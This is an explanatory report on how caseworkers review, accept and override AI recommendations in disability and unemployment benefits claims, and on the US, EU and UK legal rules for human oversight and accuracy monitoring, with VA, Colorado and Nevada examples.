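# Human Override and Accuracy Monitoring for AI Recommendations in Government Benefits Claims

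## How does an AI recommendation enter a benefits claim?

Government agencies that pay disability, unemployment, food assistance and welfare benefits increasingly give their staff software that does part of the work on a claim. The software may search a medical file, calculate an amount, flag claims for review or draft a letter. A caseworker (also called an adjudicator, claims processor or eligibility worker) usually remains responsible for the decision. The software's output is a recommendation when it proposes a decision, a rating, an amount or a next step that the caseworker can follow or depart from.

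A claim can go wrong through a wrongful denial, in which the agency refuses, reduces or ends a benefit the claimant was entitled to, or through an overpayment, in which it pays money the claimant was not entitled to. Bad software can contribute to both errors, and so can a caseworker who trusts good software too little or bad software too much. To find out which of these is happening, an agency has to start by identifying where in the claims process the software is used.

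### A disability claim

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers one of the best-documented examples. Its disability program paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

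When a veteran applies for compensation for asthma, the VA has to decide whether military service caused or worsened the condition and, if so, how disabling it is. The VA rates the disability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, and the rating largely determines the monthly payment.

The VA gathers evidence for disability claims with a tool called Automated Decision Support, which it introduced in December 2021. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that 80 percent of some 600,000 claims pending in July 2026 were still in the evidence-gathering phase. According to the Veterans Benefits Administration's *Automated Decision Support (ADS) Quick Reference Guide* (2022), the tool downloads documents from the veteran's electronic folder (more than 96 document types at the time), extracts key terms, and files them in a summary document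 with four parts: places of military service, medical evidence that bears on the official rating criteria, other medical evidence, and documents that the software could not review. Each finding carries a date, a page number and a document number so that staff can find the original.

The same data then pass through a rules engine, a program that checks them against fixed rules. If the file holds enough medical evidence to decide the claim, the system marks the claim "ready for decision" and routes it to a rater, the caseworker who will set the rating. If not, the system orders a medical examination. When the system covers only some of the medical conditions in a claim, it only drafts the examination request. According to training slides in the Veterans Benefits Administration's *Automated Decision Support*, a second group of staff, who develop claims, are responsible for completing these drafts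 and confirming that claims marked "ready for decision" are ready.

The asthma claim now reaches the rater. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told a House committee in April 2026 that the employee sees screens that show one requirement after another as satisfied, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. The rater decides whether service caused the asthma and how severe it is. The VA then sends the veteran a letter with the decision and the reasons.

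A few claims then go through quality review. Each month, a specialist re-examines three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater, The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reported in spring 2026. A separate team reviews the automation's actions. A veteran who disagrees with the decision can ask for a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee reviews the file again, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

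### An unemployment claim

Unemployment insurance decisions depend more on what people say than on their records. A worker applies to a state agency, and an adjudicator checks the application against state and federal rules. If the reason the job ended is unclear, the adjudicator interviews the worker and the employer and asks for more information. The amount of fact-finding ranges from none to a great deal, depending on the issue. The agency then issues a written determination, which the worker or the employer can appeal to a hearing officer. Reviewers later reinvestigate small samples of paid and denied claims.

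Adjudicators' capacity limits how quickly claims are processed. In the first weeks of the pandemic, initial claims rose from 220,000 a week to more than 6 million, according to a Department of Labor article that Zeichner, Perez and colleagues wrote soon after October 2023. They describe a prototype, built with Stanford University's RegLab and data from Colorado, that would sort incoming claims by whether they need additional fact-finding. The team trained the model on high-quality past determinations and tested it on past claims in a closed environment, so it made no decisions for real claimants.

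In live use, such a model would affect a claim earlier than the VA's summary does, and its mistakes might be harder to catch. If the software wrongly sorts a claim as simple, the interview may never take place, leaving the adjudicator without the fact that would have exposed the mistake. The VA's rules engine carries a similar risk when it marks a claim ready for decision and the veteran gets no examination.

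### Five kinds of tool

It helps to sort these tools by what they hand the caseworker, because that determines what there is to check.

An evidence summary appears to be the mildest form of AI recommendation. Automated Decision Support produces one, and Veterans Affairs Canada uses a comparable Claim Summary Tool, which organizes medical and service records and highlights details for staff, who make every final decision. A summary proposes no outcome, but it affects what raters look at, and a hurried rater may never open a page it leaves out.

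Rules-based calculators and warnings work on facts that someone has already entered. A food assistance calculator takes household size and income and returns a monthly amount. A warning appears when a required date is missing. The same inputs always give the same output. The VA's "ready for decision" check is also rules-based, although it runs on data that other software has extracted.

A risk score ranks or flags cases for attention. The VA's Payment Redirect Fraud model, which Thomas describes, flags changes to veterans' bank details that look fraudulent and refers them to investigators. It deals with payments rather than entitlement to benefits, but it illustrates why people need to check the cases a score flags. The VA estimates that one or two changes in 1,000 are fraudulent. If a model caught all of those and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the honest changes, it would flag about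 ten honest changes for every one or two frauds. The Colorado prototype also sorts cases by how much attention they need.

Drafting tools write a question to the claimant, a memo, or a proposed decision for the caseworker to finish. The VA prefills parts of the memos that record a veteran's exposure to toxic substances, which can take staff 30 to 60 minutes by hand, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*. A more ambitious project, Smart Ratings Recommendation, would have proposed a disability rating for a rater to review and approve, but a VA spokesman told The War Horse that the department had paused it indefinitely.

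In a fully automatic grant, no caseworker takes part. The VA has used this method since 2020 for some survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to service. The system scans the application and death certificate, extracts the data, applies fixed rules and, if the claim passes, produces the decision, the award and the letter. Claims that do not pass go to staff, so the software never denies a claim. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that the system made 8,100 automated decisions between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported the grant in most of them. Errors in at least 2 percent led to improper payments of at least $2.7 million, and nearly all the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. Task & Purpose reported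 that in one case the system took two days to approve $22,692 that the VA should not have paid.

Robert Orifici, a VA technology official, told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. His statement is compatible with the automatic grants of survivors' benefits, because those benefits are a separate program, but a listener could easily miss the distinction.

### Machine learning and fixed rules

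A machine-learning model derives its behavior from examples, such as past documents or decisions, whereas people write fixed rules line by line. The Colorado prototype and the VA's memo-drafting tool use machine learning, and the automatic grants use fixed rules. Automated Decision Support uses both. The VA's inventory of AI systems lists it as machine learning for retrieving information, while a rules engine marks a claim as ready.

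The VA's experience suggests that rules need monitoring as well as the learned part, even though anyone can read a rule. A defective rule repeats its error on every claim that meets its conditions, as the VA Office of Inspector General pointed out about the death benefits. Rules also go out of date. The office's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) traced some wrongly processed burial transportation benefits to late updates of the automation. Even a correct rule can give a wrong answer when the software that supplies its data misreads a scanned page.

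Learned models fail less uniformly, and may handle common files well but unusual ones poorly. U.S. Medicine reported that Thomas told a House subcommittee that AI follows statistical patterns from large data sets, and that veterans' experiences and needs differ from those patterns, often dramatically. With either technology, the caseworker has to notice when something on the screen is wrong.

### The dispute over Automated Decision Support

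The VA argues that the tool speeds up claims while leaving a human in charge. Devlin told the April hearing that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", and that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81. Use of the tool has grown from nearly 300,000 claims in 2023 to about 50,000 a month by April 2026, and the VA plans to apply it to 90 percent of claims by the end of 2027.

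It is unclear how much of the speed comes from the tool. The VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024 and later raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month, according to The War Horse. The department's spokesman attributed a large cut in the backlog to workload management and overtime.

Staffing is the most contentious issue. Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat from Illinois, told the July hearing that the VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, and that faulty automation left those who remained feeling like an "unpaid software tester". On October 29, the VA announced plans to hire more than 2,000 claims staff in addition to its existing 13,000 (Keller, 2026, *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors*).

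Jason Anderson, a rater who left the VA in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had missed. The staff union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), objects in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that private medical records wait 15 to 30 days for automated review before any claims processor can see them, and that the software then misstates which conditions the veteran is claiming or marks claims as ready to rate when they are not. The union represents the workers whose jobs are at stake and gives no error counts, but it describes the errors specifically enough for the VA to test for them.

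The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, investigated the VA's errors in *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, which KSL published in November 2026. The VA counted more than 66,000 errors in the collection of evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool arrived, and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The VA's press secretary answered that reviewers find more errors because veterans now request far more higher-level reviews. That is a fair objection to the raw count, but it does not explain why the share of reviewed decisions sent back for more evidence and reconsideration also rose, from about 23 to 35 percent.

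Still, the tool may not be the cause. Over the same years, the VA hired thousands of new staff and began applying the PACT Act, a complicated new law on toxic exposure. The veterans who appeal are also not a random sample. The VA's published figures do not separate automated errors from human ones, so the press secretary's statement that there is "no evidence" that the tool causes errors reflects a lack of data as much as a finding about the tool.

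Direct examination of files gives firmer evidence, though it is old. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) reviewed 60 early claims for higher ratings for high blood pressure. The summaries omitted blood pressure readings and medications and got some readings wrong. Raters had reached inaccurate determinations in 16 of the 60 claims, or 27 percent. The auditors attributed those 16 mainly to guidance the project's office gave raters, and attributed only the faults in the summaries to the technology. The VA has since changed the system, and The War Horse reported that the inspector general had signed off on its progress.

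### What a signature records

A caseworker accepts a recommendation by deciding in line with it, and overrides it by deciding otherwise or by proceeding past a warning. Caseworkers can accept or override a recommendation without reviewing it, which means looking at the underlying evidence and forming a judgment first.

What counts as accepting or overriding depends on the tool.

| Tool | Accepting | Overriding |
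| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence summary | Deciding on the evidence it lists | No distinct act; the caseworker finds and uses evidence that it omitted |
| Calculator or warning | Keeping the figure, or stopping at the warning | Entering another figure, or going past the warning |
| Risk score | Investigating the flagged case | Dropping the flagged case, or opening one without a flag |
| Drafted question or decision | Sending or signing it as it stands | Changing its substance |
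| Fully automatic grant | Nobody accepts it | Nobody can override it before payment; staff correct it afterwards |

An agency judges an override by comparing it with the reference decision, the one it treats as correct when it measures accuracy, usually because a trained reviewer has re-examined the claim. A corrective override replaces a wrong recommendation with the right decision, while a mistaken override rejects a recommendation that was right. The reviewer can also err, so the reference decision is a working standard that may be wrong.

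In *PACT Act Implementation*, a statement for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, Orto asked Congress to ensure that a qualified employee reviews all AI output before the VA acts on it. Thomas defines a "human in the loop" as someone who both reviews the output and makes the final decision. The VA can say that an employee already makes every decision on disability claims, but the employee's signature is evidence only of the decision, because it looks the same whether the rater spent an hour in the folder or read only the summary.

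Accurate decisions also do not show that a caseworker reviewed the recommendations. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a caseworker who accepts every recommendation unread will also be right 95 times in 100, and will look careful. Production quotas make this tempting.

In 2025, the Board of Veterans' Appeals considered an asthma claim that the VA had denied without an asthma examination. The Board found "significant discrepancies" between the automated summary and the veteran's service treatment records. The VA maintains that people make these decisions, but human involvement did not prevent this denial. A second human check may add little if the second reviewer sees no more of the original evidence than the first. In the blood pressure project, the VA's internal reviewers reported 100 percent accuracy for summaries that the VA Office of Inspector General had found deficient, and a contractor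 later found deficiencies in every summary it examined. To learn whether anyone checked a recommendation, an agency needs a record of what the caseworker opened and changed, and it needs someone to review some of the files again, starting from the original documents.

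## What does the law require of the human decision and of monitoring?

Two sets of rules determine whether the law requires more than a caseworker's signature. The first covers whether a person has to make the decision and how free that person is to depart from the recommendation. The second covers whether the agency has to test the tool, monitor it and switch it off when it fails. American federal rules are vague about the caseworker and fairly detailed about monitoring, while British law is roughly the reverse. The European Union has detailed rules on both, but most of them do not apply yet.

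### Federal agencies in the United States

The main American rules on monitoring come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises executive agencies. OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets out what agencies must do before and while they use "high-impact" AI.

AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. Agencies must presume that tools are high-impact if they adjudicate claims for critical federal benefits, determine whether someone remains eligible, detect fraud or set penalties. A tool remains high-impact even if a human reviews its output, so having a rater sign every disability decision would not exempt the VA from the duties that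 apply to high-impact AI.

An agency official can, however, rebut the presumption in writing by showing that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. An evidence summary is an obvious candidate, since it proposes no outcome. The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out systems that follow only human-defined rules. That appears to exclude benefit calculators and the rules behind the VA's automatic death-benefit grants, though perhaps not the software that reads the scanned death certificates.

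Before using a high-impact tool, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it through testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", in a way that can detect changes to the tool, its data or its setting. It must train the staff who use the tool, take feedback from them and the public, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate.

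The Vought memorandum is much less specific about the caseworker. It requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". Intervention implies that somebody can depart from the recommendation, but the memorandum does not specify who, at what stage, or after how much review. It also does not set an acceptable error rate or a minimum sample for monitoring, so an agency could comply with either a strict program or a weak one.

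Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

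The deadline had some effect, judging by FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 high-impact tools in use, and retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory lists only one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents. The Department of Energy relabeled two tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Several departments, including Health and Human Services, had published no update. The agencies reported all of this themselves, and a completed inventory field is weak evidence that an agency's monitoring would catch a wrong recommendation.

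The PACT Act of 2022 required the VA to send Congress a plan for modernizing its benefits technology and to describe how the plan would incorporate certain principles. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, these included that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to decide whether to approve claims.

The Act required the VA to explain how it would follow the principle, which is weaker than prohibiting end-to-end automation, and Thomas notes that the same section called for embracing automated decision support. The same principle appears in the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2022, but as a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion without binding anyone. The VA's automatic death-benefit grants are hard to reconcile with the principle on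 any reading. The inspector general objected that the VA's plan, submitted in March 2023 and supplemented in December 2024, did not fully explain those grants to Congress. The *Take Care of America's Veterans Act* (2026), a bill from the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, contains a section on a further plan for automation tools.

### State agencies and the right to a hearing

M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and food assistance. If Colorado put its prototype into use, the memorandum would not require the state to monitor it. The federal law that applies to state caseworkers was written long before machine learning.

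Some of the legal requirements concern who the caseworker is. Under the Social Security Act, a state that takes federal money to administer unemployment insurance must maintain merit-based personnel standards. The Food and Nutrition Act requires the state staff who certify households for food assistance to work under a merit system. Lawmakers designed these rules to protect public administration from patronage. The rules give a state a reason to keep the eligibility decision with a public employee, but they do not govern how much weight the employee gives a recommendation or require anyone to check the tool. A state could therefore formally comply even if a merit-system employee approved every recommendation without reviewing it.

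In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not end welfare payments without first offering the recipient a hearing. The recipient must receive timely notice of the reasons and be able to present evidence in person and confront adverse witnesses. An impartial official who did not take part in the original decision must then decide based on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons, so the official cannot simply adopt the software's output. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The Social Security Act guarantees a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment insurance claim a state denies.

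A hearing is in some ways a better safeguard than a caseworker's approval, because a second official hears from the claimant and has to start from the evidence. But a hearing helps only people who ask for one, and *Goldberg* does not require the agency to look for other claimants who received the same wrong recommendation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, point 5(a), these include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider (the organization that develops the system or has it developed) can claim an exemption for a tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Some tools that summarize evidence might qualify. The exemption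 never covers a tool that profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated analysis of their personal data, so most risk scores are not exempt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the most explicit power to override of any law discussed in this section. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and decide in any particular case to disregard, override or reverse that output. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation even when the evidence in the file contradicts it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

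The provider and the agency also both have monitoring duties. Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the agency to monitor the system in use and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which is short for benefits work because an appeal can easily take longer. The agency must also suspend use and notify the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life, and much of that data has to come from agencies. An agency that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

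None of this binds a benefits agency yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. Like the American memorandum, the Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A country can authorize such decisions through a law with suitable safeguards. Explicit consent or a contract can also justify them.

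In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling narrowed an argument that organizations had been able to make for years, that Article 22 did not apply to them as long as a person took the final step.

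The ruling matters for benefits because the Court considered what the human does with a score. The score in that case passed from one company to another, so applying the ruling to a tool that an agency runs for its own staff would extend it, though the Court's worry that organizations could otherwise evade Article 22 applies there too. The Court did not say how often staff must depart from a score before they no longer draw strongly on it.

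### The United Kingdom

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organization can now make most such decisions if it tells the person about them and lets the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which matter in nearly every disability claim. A solely automated decision that uses such data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, and do not apply to earlier decisions.

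A British benefits agency may already have the legal authority to automate decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that the minister's officials could make, as long as an official is responsible for operating it.

The word "meaningful" sets a stricter test for a benefits agency than the 2025 Act sets for the intelligence services. A decision by the intelligence services counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A benefits agency cannot rely on that opportunity alone.

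The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, sets out criteria for human involvement in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The ICO says the person involved should review the decision while it can still change, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority to alter the outcome. That person also needs training in the system's logic and limitations. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The agency should also record how the person was involved.

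One of the ICO's examples is a system that uses profiling to determine whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. The draft treats a system differently if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, on the ground that the person made the decision in advance. It is unclear how far this covers a benefits calculator. The British draft, the AI Act and M-25-21 all tend to leave fixed rules outside their strictest requirements, but the VA's death-benefit grants show that such rules need monitoring too.

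The new articles contain no separate duty to monitor a tool's accuracy. The regulator has focused more on monitoring the reviewers. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it wanted regular risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding the system.

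The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the current guidance as a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that the ICO expects to finish it later in 2026. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from May, cites evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

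The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | The person's power to depart from the recommendation | The agency's duty to monitor the tool | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-21 (US) | "Suitable" oversight and intervention, with no standard for a single decision | Test before use, monitor during use, stop if non-compliant | Deadline passed April 3, 2026 |
| PACT Act (US) | VA staff should go on deciding claims | None specific to accuracy; a plan to Congress | Plan submitted in 2023 |
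| Merit-staff rules (US) | A public employee decides; no rule on recommendations | None | In force |
| *Goldberg* (US) | An impartial official decides on the evidence at a hearing | None | Binding precedent |
| AI Act (EU) | Able to disregard, override or reverse any output | Logs, monitoring by agency and provider, suspension if a risk appears | Due December 2, 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | A person must really decide, unless an exception applies | None specific to accuracy | In force |
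| 2025 Act (UK) | Meaningful involvement in each decision, or safeguards for an automated one | None specific to accuracy; draft guidance asks for a record of human involvement | Act in force; guidance in draft |

### Two hundred denials a day

Suppose a caseworker approves all 200 denials that an AI tool recommends in one day. If she works eight hours without breaks, she has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. She could hardly have read the evidence in that time if the claims depend on medical evidence or on why someone lost a job. But her approvals alone do not prove that she ignored the files, because the tool may have been right every time, and some denials, such as those for duplicate applications, take seconds to confirm.

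In the United States, she has probably broken no rule. If she works for a federal agency and the tool counts as high-impact AI, the agency should ask whether its oversight is "suitable", but it has no time standard to measure her against. Claimants cannot enforce the memorandum, because Vought states that it creates no rights for the public. If she works for a state, the merit-staff rules are satisfied. Claimants who appeal will get a hearing, and those whose existing welfare payments she ended should get one before the money stops, but the other denials will stand.

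EU law gives them a stronger argument today. If she approves every denial, and her colleagues do much the same, the agency looks much like the lender in the SCHUFA case. A court could find that the recommendation was itself the decision, and ask whether national law authorized it and provided proper safeguards. From December 2027, the agency would also have to show that she had the authority and support to oversee the tool. A workload of 200 medical files a day would make that difficult. But the AI Act requires that she be *able* to disregard the tool, so a lenient regulator might accept an override button that she never uses.

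The British test comes closest to the right question, which is whether the caseworker assessed each claim. Under the ICO's draft criteria, the agency would need a record showing how she did so in 2.4 minutes. Without one, the denials would count as solely automated. They could still be lawful, but the agency would have to give claimants the information and rights that go with automated decisions, and for health data it would need one of the stricter justifications. The agency might face less legal risk if it admitted that the software decides and provided the safeguards than if it kept a caseworker to approve everything.

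### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which nobody had properly examined. He concluded from the available experiments that people mostly cannot.

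His second and more damaging point is that a rule requiring a human decision makes a flawed tool easier to adopt, because the agency can reassure critics that a person remains in charge. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The VA's assurances to Congress about Automated Decision Support show how this could work, because even if they are true, they don't explain how accurate the tool is.

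Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

The best reply to Green accepts much of his evidence. A caseworker who misses most wrong recommendations still catches some, and each one she catches may spare a claimant a wrongful denial. An approval given before the tool goes into use cannot catch a misread page in a particular file, because it covers the tool in general. The agency can also learn from her overrides that something has gone wrong since the approval. M-25-21 and the AI Act, both later than Green's article, combine human oversight with testing, monitoring and a duty to stop, so an agency that follows them does not rely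 on the caseworker alone.

This is a good argument for keeping the caseworker's power to override, which Green does not propose to abolish. It is less convincing as an answer to his charge that oversight rules legitimize bad tools. M-25-21 lets an agency call its oversight suitable without evidence that it works. The AI Act requires trained people with authority, which an agency can also document without knowing whether they catch mistakes. None of these laws expressly requires an agency to measure the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers override.

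## What should a caseworker be shown?

A caseworker's chance of catching a wrong recommendation depends partly on what she can check on the screen. A hypothetical unemployment claim in *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choices about what to show her. An employer cuts a Colorado worker's hourly wage from $35 to $25, calling the cut permanent and citing its budget. The worker quits within a week of the cut taking effect. The prevailing rate for the job in the area is $32 to $38.

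For someone who quits over a pay cut, Colorado's guidance requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. This cut looks unreasonable because it reduced the wage by 29 percent, to $7 below the bottom of the local range. But the file does not record whether the worker objected.

Software could show the caseworker the word "eligible" for this file, a summary of the facts, a percentage, or the question she still needs to ask. It could also show where in the file each fact came from. She could see any of this before or after forming her own view.

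### A verdict or a summary

A verdict should save the most time, because the caseworker only has to confirm it. But the word "eligible" gives her no reason to phone the worker about the objection. If she sees a summary instead, she has to apply the law herself, so she is more likely to notice the gap when she reaches the second requirement.

The reader of a summary cannot see what it leaves out. The VA's early summaries of blood pressure claims omitted readings and medications, and a rater could have discovered this only by going back to the folder. Summaries save little time if raters have to do that for every claim.

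*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI summaries did not make the students faster or improve their work. AI highlighting reduced the time they took by 30 percent, with no measured loss of quality. One explanation is that highlighting keeps readers in the original document, whereas readers of a summary have to either trust it or check it.

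In practice, agencies may get more than a summary. Utah's unemployment program uses an assistant that questions claimants and gives adjudicators case summaries, timelines and "relevant legal insights", according to Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026). The announcement comes from the vendor and gives no accuracy figures. A legal insight could easily amount to a recommended decision. If the summary of the Colorado claim included a statement that a 29 percent cut is usually unreasonable, most caseworkers would know which decision it supported.

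A tool can also give a separate verdict on each legal requirement, as Worledge and colleagues' assistant does. This makes a wrong answer easier to locate.

### Citations to the file

Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant to help a Los Angeles court review requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued does not respond. They have so far tested it only in a simulation. The cases are brought by companies that buy old consumer debts and sue to collect them. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, on average. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

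This work is similar to reviewing benefits claims because a reviewer searches a file, about 55 pages long on average, for facts that satisfy a list of legal requirements.

For each requirement, the assistant first retrieves relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. A program then looks for each extract in the case file and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the language model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining extracts. The user can click on a citation to open the original page, with the passage highlighted where possible.

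Citations are meant to save time, since checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. A reviewer who wants the date of a last payment might have to read through several exhibits, but if the assistant supplies the date and the page, she can confirm it in seconds. Citations also expose one kind of mistake, because a reader who opens the page can see when the quotation does not support the claim.

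Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. All of them had 80 minutes of training before being randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared the students' answers with reference decisions based on a majority of three independent annotations.

The students with the assistant were right on about 94 percent of requirements, compared with 88 percent for those without it. They took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The assistant helped most when students had to search documents for a particular fact. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62 percent, and errors about the date of the last payment fell by 47 percent. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the improvements there were not statistically significant.

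If this carries over to benefits, citations should help a VA rater find a blood pressure reading more than they help an adjudicator decide whether a pay cut was unreasonable.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But when the assistant was wrong, students who used it generally did somewhat worse than students who worked alone, so the wrong recommendations misled some people who would otherwise have got the answer right. The numbers were small for each requirement, but the pattern appeared across them.

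The assistant alone was right on about 93 percent of requirements, averaged across the seven. The students who used it did only about one percentage point better than if they had accepted all its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain over unaided review therefore seems to have come from the assistant being more accurate than the students.

The study can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group received the same recommendations without them. Part of the case for citations comes from earlier research that Worledge and colleagues review. In several experiments, free-form explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people check the answer against evidence showed promise in reducing this. A fluent explanation can be persuasive whether or not the recommendation is right, and it may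 not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The students were also new to the work, had more time per case than court staff do, and used the assistant for only a few hours. They might have checked fewer citations after six months of using it. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should provide more evidence on this.

I still expect citations to be worth having in almost any tool that reads a claimant's file, but they cannot reveal a document that the tool overlooked. The VA's summary partly addresses this by listing the documents that the software could not review. A benefits tool should do the same, and should also list the documents that it reviewed but did not cite.

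### Before or after the caseworker's own judgment

If the caseworker sees "eligible" before she opens the file, she may read the file for support and stop when she finds some. If she decides first, she can look again wherever her answer differs from the tool's. This takes more time because she still has to do the full review. She may also defend her first answer when the tool is right, and a caseworker with a quota could enter any answer just to see the recommendation.

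The court study does not settle the matter because its screen showed the recommendation directly above the question the student had to answer. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals puts the human stage first, although nobody seems to have chosen that order to guard against automation bias.

In Nevada, an appeals referee conducts the hearing and then writes a decision. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation has worked with Google on software that drafts the decision. The software uses the transcript and documents from the hearing and, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a database of Nevada unemployment law and previous appeals. The referee then checks the draft and signs the ruling.

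The referee has therefore heard the witnesses before seeing the draft. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, said that referees could check a draft in three to five minutes because they had taken part in the hearing and knew what to look for.

That argument is reasonable for a short hearing, but Stanfield also said hearings can last up to five hours, and nobody can compare a draft with a five-hour transcript in five minutes. The referee would be checking the draft against memory. Hearing the evidence first also doesn't guarantee that she has made up her mind before the draft arrives. The department could ask her to record the outcome and whom she believed before she opens the draft, which would take a minute or two.

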